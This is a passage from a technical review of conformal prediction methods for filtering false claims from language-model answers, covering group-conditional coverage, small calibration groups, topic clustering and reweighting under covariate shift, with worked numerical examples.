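Ye and colleagues tested three sets of features for Conditional Factuality Control (CFC) on TriviaQA: answer entropy, the highest verifier loss among the sampled answers, and a combination of the two that divides questions into a hard group and an easy group. They chose the combination. The table shows coverage in the worst group at a 70% target, which was 49.3% with a single threshold.

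| Features | CFC, truncated | CFC, full, stricter target |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 45.1% | 53.2% |
| Highest verifier loss | 56.5% | 57.4% |
| Chosen groups | 62.8% | 69.2% |

With entropy alone, the truncated version did worse than a single threshold but the full version did slightly better, so some of the loss comes from truncation. Overall coverage in the last column was between 70.0% and 70.7% for all three sets of features, so the advantage of the chosen groups doesn't come from returning correct answers more often overall.

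They had an advantage, though, because Ye and colleagues measured coverage on those same two groups. The comparison therefore shows that conditioning on a group helps that group, but it is weak evidence about which features best describe difficulty. A fairer test would measure coverage on groups that none of the candidates define, such as questions grouped by subject or by how often the answer appears in a large collection of text.

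Cherian and colleagues' biography experiment was a somewhat harder test because their threshold was a cubic function of page views, which can't reproduce the five bands exactly. Coverage in the bands was still close to the target. They also capped page views at the 95th percentile because the largest values caused numerical problems, so the filter used the same page-view value for the top 5% of subjects.

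Rubashevskii and colleagues tested how much their results depend on the embedding. In the main experiments, they reduced each prompt's embedding from 768 numbers to 32 with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the prompts vary most. They then changed one part of the method at a time, using Mistral 7B's answers on the eight everyday subjects and an 80% target. The table shows the range of coverage bias for each kind of change.

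| What they changed | Coverage bias, in points |
|---|---|
| Embedding model (four models) | 0.52–0.84 |
| Number of components (4 to 32) | 0.52–1.49 |
| Share of data used for learning | 0.52–0.74 |
| Neural network settings | 0.42–1.90 |

In the same test, coverage bias was 3.63 points with a single threshold and 0.36 with separate thresholds for each category. Every version of the learned threshold therefore had a bias much closer to that of separate thresholds than the single threshold did, except perhaps the worst network, which stopped training too early. Only the way the data were divided mattered less than the choice of embedding model. More components or a deeper network made the predicted quantile more variable.

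This is reassuring about broad topics, but every version was tested on the same eight categories, so the tests don't show whether any of the embeddings separate famous landmarks from obscure ones.

### Learning the groups from the scores

Two prompts can safely share a threshold if their conformity scores have similar distributions, even if one is about a bridge and the other about a tax rule. Zhang and Candès base their method, posterior conformal prediction, on this idea. Embeddings group prompts by meaning instead, so they are not quite suited to calibration.

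The method models each score as coming from one of several clusters, with probabilities that depend on the features. Suppose a claim filter has two clusters of prompts: "steady" prompts, where false claims mostly get low confidence, and "erratic" prompts, where the model makes confident errors. The method estimates that a new prompt has a 70% chance of being erratic. It then draws cluster labels at random with these probabilities. Say it draws ten and gets eight "erratic" and two "steady".

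Each calibration prompt gets a weight equal to the chance that it would have produced the same sequence of labels. If its own probability of being erratic is q, the weight is

q⁸ × (1 − q)².

This is about 0.0067 for q = 0.8, 0.0010 for q = 0.5, and 0.0000016 for q = 0.2, so a calibration prompt with q = 0.8 counts about seven times as much as one with q = 0.5 and about 4,000 times as much as one with q = 0.2. The threshold is the weighted quantile of the conformity scores. The new prompt also gets a weight, and because its score is unknown, the method treats the score as infinite. If the new prompt's share of the total weight exceeds α, the filter has to delete everything.

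The method conditions on randomly drawn labels because the exact probabilities could identify the new prompt. If no other prompt had exactly a 70% chance of being erratic, conditioning on that number would amount to requiring pointwise coverage. Many prompts, however, could have produced eight "erratic" labels out of ten, so the method can still use data from other prompts. Drawing more labels brings the guarantee closer to pointwise coverage if the cluster model is accurate, but leaves fewer calibration prompts with much weight.

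Coverage is at least 1 − α among cases with the same draw, even if the clusters don't correspond to real groups. But with poor clusters, the guarantee would apply to groups that are only weakly related to errors.

In one of Zhang and Candès' simulations, only one of six features affected the size of the errors. Their method kept coverage near its 90% target across the range of that feature. A method that gave more weight to examples with similar values on all six features lost coverage, apparently because the five irrelevant features influenced the weights. Gibbs and colleagues' regression also lost coverage at both ends of the range, because it included only linear terms and the errors grew nonlinearly. An operator can therefore pick the right variable and still get poor coverage by entering it in the wrong form.

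On data about crime in US communities, the single threshold gave around 80% coverage in the worst slice of the feature space. Zhang and Candès' method raised this to nearly 90% with prediction intervals about as long as before. The errors varied with household income but largely not with population size, and so did the method's clusters. But Zhang and Candès expect less benefit when a model's performance varies across many separate regions, since the method then needs many clusters. This may well be true of a language model, which can be accurate about one town and inaccurate about the next. Their datasets cover crime, news articles, superconductors and medical spending, so how well the method would sort prompts is an open question.

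*Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023) presents a simpler version for classifiers with many labels. It merges labels with similar scores into clusters and sets one threshold per cluster. The guarantee holds for each cluster, but extends to every label in a cluster only if the labels' scores are exchangeable, for instance because they have the same distribution. An operator with hundreds of narrow topics could merge topics in the same way, with the same limitation.

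### Searching for groups that fail

An operator may also want to search for low-coverage groups that nobody thought to list. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) compares several search methods. One common method looks for the worst "slab" by projecting the features onto many different lines and finding the interval with the lowest coverage. This search exaggerates failures when there are too few test examples, even if coverage is uniform, and it handles categories such as topic labels poorly. The paper proposes using a classifier to estimate how coverage depends on the features. If the classifier can predict failures on fresh prompts, coverage must be uneven.

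Fresh prompts are essential because a search over thousands of slabs will always find one with low measured coverage, just as the lowest of 50 equally good groups looks bad by chance. An operator can use one set of checked answers to find a suspicious group, another to set its threshold and a third to measure the resulting coverage. Cherian and colleagues split their medical data this way, with 1,421 questions for learning the scoring function and other parts of the method, 2,354 for calibration and 500 for testing.

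Zhang and Candès learn the clusters without setting aside separate data. For each possible outcome of the new case, they add the case with that outcome to the calibration data and learn the clusters again, so the new case is treated the same way as the old ones. This keeps more data for calibration but requires more computation. They still use the data that trained the prediction model to choose the number of clusters and the number of random labels.

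Independent data are no protection against small samples. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) gives a bound for a method that learns a transformation to make coverage more even across subgroups. With m calibration examples and n test examples from a group G, all independent of the training data, the bound on measured coverage is

1 − α − Δ − √(log(4/δ) / 2n) − √(log(4/δ) / 2m),

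where Δ is the unevenness that the transformation leaves in the group and δ is the chance that the bound fails. Suppose the transformation is perfect, so Δ is zero. With 1,000 calibration examples, 100 test examples from the group, a 90% target and δ = 0.1, the bound is still only about 72%. Actual coverage would usually be much better, but the operator couldn't prove it from this formula.

### Named groups or embeddings?

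Rubashevskii and colleagues criticise Cherian and colleagues' approach for relying on predefined groups and hand-designed features. Embeddings avoid that work and can capture differences between prompts that nobody listed. Cherian and colleagues present group-conditional calibration as an interpretable alternative to a pointwise guarantee, which no method can give.

The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Users can apply a guarantee about named groups, such as "among questions about rare diseases, 90% of filtered answers contain no false claim." They can judge whether their question fits, and an outside auditor can collect such questions and check the guarantee. A guarantee about prompts whose 32 embedding numbers are similar is of little use to anyone. Rubashevskii and colleagues' theorem doesn't provide one anyway, since it guarantees only marginal coverage.

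A group that is easy to name may still be the wrong one to condition on. The demographic groups in the Alzheimer's audit were clearly defined, but dividing the data by them did not reveal the problem. An operator who chooses the groups can also, even unintentionally, choose ones that make the system look good.

Combining the two seems better than choosing between them. The operator can state the guarantee for named groups, including groups based on some measure of rarity and of difficulty, and use embeddings or learned clusters to adjust the threshold within each group. Zhang and Candès do this in the medical survey. They keep the guarantee for women and for men, but within each sex they give more weight to people with similar characteristics. This is meant to restore the coverage that atypical members lose under separate thresholds. Learned clusters can also suggest new groups to name. In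 the crime data, one cluster consisted mainly of low-income communities, a description that people can easily understand and test on new data.

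## What happens when a topic has few calibration examples?

A guarantee for a particular topic requires checked answers on that topic, and a random sample of prompts contains few on rare topics. If there are too few checked answers, the operator can't set a threshold. With slightly more, the operator can set one, but it depends heavily on which prompts happened to be checked.

### The smallest usable group

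For a group with n calibration answers, the threshold is the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest conformity score. There are only n scores, so this score exists only if

(n + 1)(1 − α) ≤ n, which rearranges to n ≥ 1/α − 1.

A topic needs at least 9 calibration answers for a 90% target, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. With fewer, the usual convention, which Rubashevskii and colleagues follow, is to set the threshold to infinity. A claim filter then deletes every claim. In classification, as *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026) explains, the prediction set includes every label. *Probe Before You Preach* (2026) uses language models to diagnose pupils' mistakes in algebra and calibrates separately for each curriculum topic. Its theorem includes the minimum as a condition, requiring α to exceed 1/(n+1) in every group.

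A randomised filter can do slightly better. With four calibration answers and α = 0.1, it can delete everything half of the time and use the highest of the four scores otherwise. Coverage is 100% in the first case and 80% in the second, so it averages 90%. In general, when n is below the minimum, the filter deletes everything with probability 1 − α(n+1). With no calibration answers, it deletes everything 90% of the time, as does the filter that ignores the data.

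Noh and colleagues' printed algorithm leaves out the "+1", so it returns a threshold even for a group of five answers, which hides the shortage of calibration examples.

When a topic has just over the minimum number of calibration answers, adding more can make the filter stricter. At a 90% target, the threshold is the highest score when the group has 9 to 18 answers. The highest of 18 scores tends to exceed the highest of nine, so average coverage rises from 90% to 94.7%. With 19 answers, the operator can use the second-highest score, and average coverage returns to 90%. In groups of 9 to 18, a single labelling mistake can also set the threshold for the whole topic if a checker wrongly marks a confident true claim as false.

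### How coverage varies with the calibration set

A group's coverage on new prompts is the share of their conformity scores at or below the group's threshold. That threshold is computed from the calibration set, so coverage depends on which answers happened to be in the set.

If scores vary continuously, their distribution doesn't matter. Replace each score with the share of the group's scores below it, and the n calibration values become random draws spread evenly between 0 and 1. Coverage is the k-th smallest of these draws, where k is the conformal rank. It follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k, which has

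mean k/(n + 1) and variance k(n + 1 − k) / ((n + 1)²(n + 2)).

The variance is roughly α(1 − α)/(n + 2), so halving the standard deviation takes about four times as many answers. The table gives values for a 90% target.

| Calibration answers | Average coverage | Standard deviation | Chance of coverage below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 90.0% | 9.0 points | 23% |
| 20 | 90.5% | 6.3 points | 18% |
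| 50 | 90.2% | 4.1 points | 11% |
| 88 | 91.0% | 3.0 points | 4% |
| 1,000 | 90.0% | 0.9 points | under 0.01% |

The row for 88 answers describes the least-viewed people in Cherian and colleagues' set of biographies, who make up 1.5% of the data, or about 88 of the 5,890 calibration biographies. At a 90% target, a separate threshold for this group would be the 81st smallest score, with seven scores above it. At 95%, only three scores would be above the threshold, and at 99% the filter would have to delete every biography in the group. Dividing the group further, say into ten professions, would leave most professions with too few biographies even for a 90% target.

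*Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) warns that with few calibration examples, actual coverage is often well below the average guarantee, and proposes a guarantee meant to remain useful at small sizes. One way to construct such a guarantee is to use the Beta distribution to choose a higher-ranked calibration score as the threshold, so that coverage reaches the target in at least 90% of calibration draws. This raises the minimum group size, because with n calibration examples, even using the highest score as the threshold gives coverage below a 90% target with probability 0.9ⁿ.

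| Target coverage | Minimum for the average guarantee | Minimum for 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 22 |
| 95% | 19 | 45 |
| 99% | 99 | 230 |

For the 88 biographies, the operator would use the 84th smallest score instead of the 81st. This would raise average coverage to about 94% but delete more text.

### Thirty checked answers

Recent experiments on language models that look up documents before answering use very small calibration sets, even without dividing them by topic. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) tests GPT-6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model, and Llama 3.1 8B on three question-answering datasets. For each combination of model and dataset, it repeatedly splits 60 checked answers into 30 for calibration and 30 for testing. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses calibration and test sets of the same sizes with GPT-4o-mini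 and Llama 3.1 8B.

With 30 calibration answers, a 90% target sets the cutoff at the 28th smallest score, and a 95% target sets it at the highest. At the 95% target, average coverage is 96.8% if scores are continuous, but about one calibration set in five gives coverage below 95%. At the 90% target, about one in seven gives coverage below 85%.

Both papers use 100 splits, and averaging over them hides this variation. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* notes that its 100 runs divide the same outputs in different ways and don't repeat the retrieval and generation. These sample sizes also limit the use of separate thresholds for each topic. Thirty answers spread evenly over three topics would give each topic ten scores. That is enough to set a threshold at a 90% target, where it equals the highest score, but not at 95%.

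### Merging similar topics

Topics with few calibration examples can share a threshold if their conformity scores are similar. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*, by Ding and colleagues, applies this idea to image labels. The method uses part of the calibration data to group the labels and the rest to set the thresholds. It summarises each label's scores by several quantiles, such as the median and the 90th percentile, and groups labels with similar quantiles, giving more influence to labels with more data.

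The more the score distributions of merged labels differ, the weaker the coverage guarantee for each label. Suppose that for any two labels in a cluster, the shares of their scores at or below any given cutoff differ by at most ε. Then coverage for each label is at least 1 − α − ε.

The table shows results for ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 labels, at a 90% coverage target. The coverage gap is the average absolute difference between each label's coverage and the target, in percentage points. Set size is the average number of labels in a prediction set.

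| Average examples per label | Single threshold: gap, set size | Separate thresholds: gap, set size | Clusters: gap, set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.2, 1.9 | 7.7, 354.4 | 4.9, 2.5 |
| 20 | 5.2, 1.9 | 5.4, 23.0 | 3.9, 2.7 |
| 50 | 5.3, 1.9 | 3.4, 5.1 | 3.1, 2.6 |
| 75 | 5.2, 1.9 | 2.8, 4.2 | 2.8, 2.7 |

With an average of ten examples per label, using a separate threshold for each label did worse than using a single threshold for all of them. Labels with fewer than nine examples had to be included in every prediction set, which made the sets large. Clustering helped most at 20 to 50 examples per label. By 75 examples per label, separate thresholds matched clustering on coverage but still produced larger sets.

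Ding and colleagues recommend a single threshold for all labels when most labels have fewer than about ten examples, a shared threshold for each cluster of labels at around 20 to 75 examples, and a separate threshold for each label once even the rarest has about 100. They caution that these boundaries depend on the data and the scoring function.

The method does little for the rarest labels. It puts any label with too few examples to estimate its quantiles into a "null" cluster, and computes that cluster's threshold from all labels together. A topic with five checked answers would therefore get the same threshold as it would without clustering, and no guarantee of its own.

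*A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) also tries merging labels by a known hierarchy, which needs no scores from the rare label. For example, an operator could group lighthouses with other coastal buildings. Compared with a common threshold, merging gave slightly better coverage for each label but less efficient predictions. The hierarchy makes the groups easier to understand, but related subjects don't always have similar scores.

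Noh and colleagues tested clustering on language-model answers divided into 24 groups. When each group had its own threshold, coverage varied widely between runs. Merging groups with similar conformity scores into eight clusters made coverage more stable, but some groups' average coverage no longer matched the target.

Much of the variation in coverage probably came from testing on so few answers. With 1,500 calibration and 500 test answers, equal groups would each have about 62 calibration answers and 21 test answers. At a 90% target, the choice of calibration answers would contribute a standard deviation of about 3.7 points, and measuring coverage on only 21 answers about 6.6. Merging groups reduces only the first, so the combined figure would fall from about 7.5 points to 6.9. Noh and colleagues describe a substantial gain in stability, perhaps because their groups were unequal and merging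 helped the smallest ones more.

### A pooled threshold that fails one topic

Suppose an operator has 32 checked answers about castles but only eight about lighthouses, which is one short of the minimum for a 90% target, and so pools them. The conformity scores are spread evenly between 0 and 0.8 for castles and between 0 and 1 for lighthouses. The lighthouse scores go higher because the model makes more confident mistakes about lighthouses.

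With plenty of data in this 80:20 mix, the pooled threshold would settle at 0.75:

castles: 0.75 / 0.8 = 93.75%
lighthouses: 0.75 / 1 = 75%
overall: 0.8 × 93.75% + 0.2 × 75% = 90%.

The two distributions differ most at a score of 0.8, with 100% of castle scores and 80% of lighthouse scores at or below it. This difference gives an ε of 0.2, so the theorem guarantees at least 70% coverage for each topic. If the two topics were equally common, the threshold would be 0.8 and lighthouse coverage would be 80%. The rarer topic loses more coverage because its scores have less influence on the threshold.

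The operator couldn't detect this difference from the data. Even if both topics had the same distribution, samples of 32 and eight would typically show a largest gap of about 0.3 by chance, more than the true gap of 0.2. Merging requires assuming that the topics are similar, and the rare topic has too few answers to test that assumption.

One more lighthouse answer would make nine, enough to set a separate threshold at the highest score. Coverage would average 90%, with a standard deviation of 9 points across calibration sets, but it would exceed the pooled threshold's 75% in about 92% of them. The separate threshold can therefore be better despite its noise, because the pooled one is too low, although it would also delete more.

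### Fitting a curve or shrinking the difference

Cherian and colleagues set the threshold with a cubic function of page views instead of dividing people into groups. All 5,890 calibration biographies help estimate the function's four coefficients, so the threshold for the 88 least-viewed people doesn't depend on their biographies alone. However, those 88 people no longer have their own exact guarantee as a group.

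The curve probably gives a person with 50 views almost the same threshold as one with 900. Its features are powers of the number of views, which runs to at least 100,000. The two people are close together on that scale, so their thresholds will differ much only if the curve is very steep near zero. The group with 100 to 999 views supplied about 1,140 calibration biographies, and it probably determines most of the threshold for the smallest group. This is another form of pooling, and it works if the model's errors change little between 50 and 900 views.

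In other experiments, Cherian and colleagues used both the view count and an indicator for each popularity band. The indicators restore the guarantee for the smallest band, but that guarantee then relies on about 80 calibration biographies.

Between a common threshold and a separate one, an operator can give the rare topic its own adjustment and penalise large adjustments. Cherian and colleagues prove how much coverage this costs. As before, Z is 1 if the filtered answer meets the standard and 0 otherwise. Let g be the fitted threshold function and P the penalty. For every function f in the class,

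E( f(X) × (Z − (1 − α)) ) = −E( rate at which P(g) grows when a little of f is added to g ).

Without a penalty the right side is zero, which gives the exact guarantee. For a simple penalty, we can work out what the formula implies. Suppose the threshold is a common value plus an adjustment β for the rare topic, the penalty is λβ², and the topic's share of prompts is p. Taking f as the topic's indicator and dividing by p gives

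coverage on the topic = 1 − α − 2λβ/p,

where β stands for its average over calibration sets. If the topic needs a higher threshold, β is positive and coverage is too low.

With β = 0.2 and λ = 0.00075, coverage falls 2 percentage points short for a topic with a share of p = 1.5%. With the same penalty, the shortfall would be only 0.1 points for a topic with a 30% share. The penalty therefore reduces coverage far more for a rare topic than for a common one.

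Without the penalty, a topic with three answers and its own adjustment would have an infinite threshold at α = 0.1. The penalty keeps the adjustment finite, so the filter can retain some text for topics below the minimum size, but those topics no longer have a full 90% guarantee. As λ grows, a topic's threshold approaches the common one.

### Borrowing answers from others

Several organisations may each have a few answers on the same rare topic. *Efficient Federated Conformal Prediction with Group-Conditional Guarantee* (2026) studies calibration when several parties hold the data and communicate with a central server. A party doesn't need examples from every group, as long as each group is covered by at least one contributing party's prompts. If five hospitals each had four checked answers about a rare disease, together they would have 20, enough for a 95% target.

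The guarantee applies to prompts drawn from the mix of all parties' prompts, so coverage can fall short for one hospital if its patients ask harder questions about the disease than the others' do. The groups must also be named in advance, so the method doesn't cover private, unknown or newly emerging groups.

Data from other topics or tasks can also help train the scoring function, so the filter keeps more true claims. The guarantee holds even if those data differ from the rare topic, but setting the threshold still requires the same minimum number of answers.

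### Checking more answers on rare topics

The most direct remedy is to check more answers on the rare topic. If a topic makes up 1.5% of prompts, an operator who samples at random from all prompts must check about 600 answers to expect nine on that topic, and about 6,600 to expect 99. An operator who samples at random within the topic needs to check only those nine or 99 answers, and the topic's own guarantee still holds.

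Dividing calibration examples equally among topics can make coverage much less variable for rare topics and only slightly more variable for common ones. If Cherian and colleagues had divided their 5,890 calibration biographies equally among the five popularity bands, each band would have had 1,178. With a 90% coverage target and a separate threshold for each band, the standard deviation of coverage in the smallest band would fall from 3.0 percentage points to 0.9. In the largest band, which would lose about half of its 2,300 biographies, it would rise from 0.6 to 0.9. To set a single threshold for all bands, this sample would need to be reweighted to match the users' mix of prompts.

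Some topics don't have enough prompts for a larger calibration set. Wikipedia can supply more names of little-known people, but a service that has received only six questions about a disease can't sample 99. Its staff could write the rest, but people who know the disease may ask clearer or more specific questions than patients do, and the guarantee would then apply to questions like the staff's. If the threshold is too strict because sources are scarce and checkers mark true claims as false, checking more answers won't fix it.

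## What if deployment prompts differ from calibration prompts?

A calibration set reflects the questions people were asking when someone collected it, and users may later ask about other things. Suppose a filter has 95% coverage on common topics and 70% on rare ones. If 80% of prompts are on common topics, overall coverage is

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%.

If specialists then start using the service and half of all prompts are on rare topics, overall coverage falls to 82.5%, even though the filter and the model haven't changed.

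The difference is called a covariate shift if the mix of prompts changes but the chance of a correct answer to any given prompt stays the same. An operator who knows how the mix has changed can adjust the threshold without checking any new answers, provided each prompt's whole distribution of conformity scores also stays the same.

### Weighting the calibration prompts

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give each calibration prompt a weight equal to the density ratio:

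w(x) = (how common x is in deployment) / (how common x is in calibration).

In the example, the weight is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for common topics and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for rare ones, provided the mix of prompts within each topic is the same in deployment as in calibration. A prompt on a rare topic counts four times as much as one on a common topic.

The reasoning extends the ranking argument for the ordinary threshold. Imagine the n calibration prompts and the new one in a pile, with nothing to show which is new. If they are exchangeable, each is equally likely to be the new one. After a shift, the probability of drawing this pile with prompt i as the new one is the product of all the prompts' calibration probabilities, multiplied by w(xᵢ). The product is the same whichever prompt is new, so

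P(prompt i is the new one) = w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ₊₁)).

These are the normalised weights. The threshold is the lowest value such that prompts scoring at or below it hold at least 1 − α of the total weight. The new prompt's score is unknown, so the method treats it as infinite, which can only raise the threshold. If all the weights are equal, this gives the ordinary conformal rank.

In the first worked example, nine invented prompts gave an ordinary threshold of 0.71 at α = 0.2. Suppose the answers scoring 0.58 and 0.86 were on rare topics and have a weight of 4 each, while the other seven have a weight of 1. If the new prompt is on a common topic, the total weight, including the new prompt's, is 16, and answers scoring at or below the threshold must account for 80% of that, or 12.8. The answers scoring up to 0.71 weigh only 11, so the threshold rises to 0.86. If the new prompt is on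 a rare topic, the total is 19 and the required weight is 15.2. All nine calibration answers together weigh only 15, so the filter has to delete everything.

With a large calibration set, the new prompt's own weight barely affects the threshold, so all prompts get nearly the same one. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) points out that the weighted quantile, which sets the threshold, shrinks when easier cases become more common. A claim filter would then delete fewer claims.

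### What weighting leaves uneven

The theorem guarantees at least 1 − α coverage on average over the new mix. It doesn't guarantee this within each topic.

In the previous section's example, conformity scores ran evenly up to 0.8 for castles and 1 for lighthouses, and a threshold of 0.75 gave 90% coverage on the 80:20 mix. If the mix changes to 50:50 and the threshold stays the same, overall coverage falls to 84.4%. Weighting raises the threshold to 0.80, which restores the 90% average, but coverage is 100% on castles and only 80% on lighthouses.

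A separate threshold for each topic would bring both topics to 90%, so an operator with enough checked answers on each doesn't need weights to handle a change in the mix of topics. Weights are more useful when a topic has too few checked answers to set its own threshold, or when the prompts change in ways that the named topics don't capture.

### The loss of effective sample size

Suppose 20 of 1,000 calibration prompts are on rare topics, but half of the deployment prompts are. The weights are 0.5/0.02 = 25 for a rare prompt and 0.5/0.98 ≈ 0.51 for a common one, so the 20 rare answers hold half of the total weight. A standard rule of thumb for the effective sample size gives

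(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ² = 1,000² / (20 × 25² + 980 × 0.51²) ≈ 78.

With 78 answers, coverage at a 90% target has a standard deviation of about 3.4 points across calibration sets, compared with 0.9 points for 1,000 unweighted answers. Tibshirani and colleagues tested the rule by running the unweighted method on a random subset as large as the effective sample size. Coverage varied about as much as it did with the weighted method on the full set.

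The rule is too optimistic when most failures are on topics with large weights. In the opening example, rare topics account for 86% of the failures once they make up half of the prompts. Pournaderi (2026) derives a more cautious effective size in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*. It is the number of calibration prompts divided by the average weight among the fraction α of deployment prompts with the largest weights. At α = 0.1, these are all rare prompts with a weight of 25, so the effective size is 1,000/25 = 40. If every failure is on a rare topic, Pournaderi's variance formula gives a standard deviation of about 4.6 points.

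Deleting common prompts until the calibration set matches the new mix would also leave about 40 prompts, 20 of each kind. Pournaderi describes an existing method that deletes prompts at random, keeping each one with a probability proportional to its weight.

The threshold may depend on very few answers. If nearly all the highest scores belong to rare prompts, the threshold for a new rare prompt at a 90% target is the fourth-highest of the 20 rare-prompt scores.

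The effective calibration size falls less when the over-represented group is still small in deployment. In Pournaderi's main example, a subgroup grows from 0.05% of the calibration population to 1% of the deployment population, so its weight is about 21. With α = 0.05, the average weight in the relevant part of the mix is 5.2, because most of that part lies outside the subgroup. The effective size is therefore about a fifth of the actual size, compared with a twenty-first if it were calculated from the largest weight.

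### Estimating the density ratio

If only the topic shares have changed, the operator can compute each topic's weight by dividing its share of the deployment log by its share of the calibration set. Tibshirani and colleagues describe a similar case in which one hospital has checked outcomes and another wants predictions for its own patients. The second hospital shares most of its data on each patient but withholds one sensitive characteristic and gives only the proportion of patients who have it. That proportion is enough to compute the weights if patients with the characteristic are alike in both hospitals and patients without it are also alike in both.

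For more complicated shifts, the operator can train a classifier to tell deployment prompts from calibration prompts. If it gives a prompt a probability p̂ of coming from deployment, the weight is

ŵ = p̂ / (1 − p̂).

A prompt with p̂ = 0.8 has a weight of 4, and one with p̂ = 0.2 has a weight of 0.25. The relative sizes of the two samples don't matter, because changing them multiplies every weight by the same constant. The classifier needs deployment prompts but no checked answers to them.

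Tibshirani and colleagues tried this on 1,503 NASA measurements of noise from aerofoils (wing sections), resampling the test data to create a known shift. At a 90% target, average coverage over 5,000 random splits was 82.2% without weights, 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with weights from either of two classifiers. This was a favourable test because the data had only five features and one of the classifiers, logistic regression, had exactly the right form for the shift. The other, a random forest, sometimes gave a probability of exactly 1 and therefore an infinite weight, so they limited its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99. Some of its prediction intervals were still much longer than those from logistic regression.

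Prompt embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so a classifier can often separate calibration prompts from deployment prompts almost perfectly. Nearly all the calibration prompts then get tiny weights and the deployment prompts get enormous ones, so the filter deletes everything.

### Wrong weights and missing topics

Pournaderi cites a result by Lei and Candès that using estimated weights lowers average coverage by at most half the weights' average absolute error over the calibration population. For topic shares, this bound equals the share of prompts that the operator has assigned to the wrong topic.

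Suppose lighthouses make up 50% of deployment prompts but the operator estimates 30%. The bound allows a loss of 20 percentage points. The actual loss is much smaller. The weighted threshold would be 0.766 instead of 0.80, which gives about 86% coverage. The bound is larger than the actual loss because it must also hold for topics whose scores differ far more than those of castles and lighthouses.

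If the calibration population contains no prompts on a topic, computing the density ratio for that topic requires dividing by zero. The theorem excludes this case, and no choice of weights can help because there are no calibration answers on the topic to weight. The standard method still gives a new prompt on that topic a weight large enough to exceed a share α of the total, so the filter deletes the whole answer. The operator loses this safeguard if they simplify the method by leaving out the new prompt's weight.

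### Weighting prompts by their embeddings

In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) adapt the weighted method to prompts. They turn each prompt into an embedding of 384 numbers and train a classifier to distinguish calibration prompts from a batch of deployment prompts. They then compute the usual weights but replace the new prompt's weight with a constant λ, the largest weight in the calibration set.

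They describe the weights as reflecting how close a calibration prompt is to the test prompt. In their algorithm, however, the weights depend on the whole deployment batch, and every prompt in the batch gets the same threshold. A question about lighthouses in a batch mostly about castles therefore gets a threshold suited to castles.

If the estimated weights are correct, this threshold is at least as strict as the standard weighted one for any prompt whose weight is λ or less. It is more lenient for prompts with larger weights, which are the ones least like anything in the calibration set. Lin and colleagues introduce λ because the standard method would return every possible answer for these prompts, which is useless. As a result, their method lacks the standard method's safeguard for topics missing from the calibration set.

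Their theorem reflects this. It guarantees

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ E(πᵢ × TVᵢ),

where πᵢ is calibration prompt i's normalised weight. TVᵢ is a distance between 0 and 1 that measures how much the joint distribution of the scores changes if prompt i's score trades places with the new prompt's. Nobody can compute the sum from the calibration data, because it depends on scores in deployment.

Lin and colleagues also bound the sum by assuming smoothness, meaning that the score distributions of two prompts differ by at most L times the distance between their embeddings. The loss of coverage is then at most 2L times the weighted average distance from the calibration prompts to the new one. In a varied batch, most prompts are far from each other, so this bound can be large even with perfect weights, for which Tibshirani and colleagues' theorem guarantees the full 1 − α coverage.

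Lin and colleagues tested 16 open models, including Llama 2, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, on multiple-choice questions from MMLU with six options each. They calibrated on one of 17 subjects and tested on another, for 272 ordered pairs. With the ordinary threshold, every model's coverage fell well below the 90% target on some pairs, and several models fell below it on more than half. The weighted method had higher median coverage for all 16 models and far fewer pairs below the target, with modestly larger answer sets. Results were similar with three embedding models and three kinds of classifier. The paper reports the results in charts, without exact values.

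It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from choosing the right calibration questions. Coverage improved most for the pairs where the ordinary threshold did worst, which Lin and colleagues take as evidence that the method adapts to the shift rather than just enlarging every set. But a larger shift also tends to make the weights more uneven, which gives λ a larger share of the total and so makes the threshold stricter for any set of questions. When the researchers lowered λ below the default, coverage could fall short for pairs with large shifts, so λ seems to account for some of the improvement. A comparison with an equally cautious unweighted threshold would be useful, but their main baseline was the ordinary threshold.

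The shifts were also extreme, since one subject replaced another completely. The study measured average coverage over each test subject, so it doesn't show whether rare topics within a subject were covered. Lin and colleagues leave open-ended answers to future work.

### Weighting by closeness to one prompt

Localised methods do use a different set of weights for each prompt. They give more weight to calibration prompts that are close to the new one, for example

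weight = exp(−distance² / 2h²),

where the bandwidth h sets how quickly the weight falls. At a distance of h the weight is 0.61, and at 3h it is 0.01. The method doesn't need to know the deployment mix, because it tries to make coverage right in every neighbourhood.

The obvious way to weight calibration prompts by closeness to the new prompt can fail badly even without a shift. Suppose the target is 90%, half of all prompts are general history questions, and ten specialist topics make up 5% each. Each specialist topic is close to the general questions but far from the other nine, and the method weights all nearby prompts equally and ignores the rest. General questions then make up 50/55, or 91%, of a specialist prompt's neighbours. If all the general questions have lower conformity scores than the specialist ones, the threshold for a specialist prompt falls among the general scores, and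 no specialist answer is covered. All the general questions are covered, so overall coverage is 50%.

*Localized Conformal Prediction* (Guan, 2021) restores marginal coverage, without assumptions about the distribution, by changing the quantile. It applies the same local rule to the n calibration prompts and the new prompt, and adjusts the rule's level until it covers the target share of them. The results on local coverage need extra assumptions, such as smoothness.

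Hore and Barber (*Conformal prediction with local weights*, 2023) instead centre the weights on a point drawn at random near the new prompt. Once that point is fixed, the new prompt behaves like a draw from the calibration mix reweighted towards the point. This is a covariate shift with known weights, so Tibshirani and colleagues' theorem applies. In the history example, the random point sometimes falls on the far side of a specialist topic, with few general questions nearby, and the threshold is then high enough.

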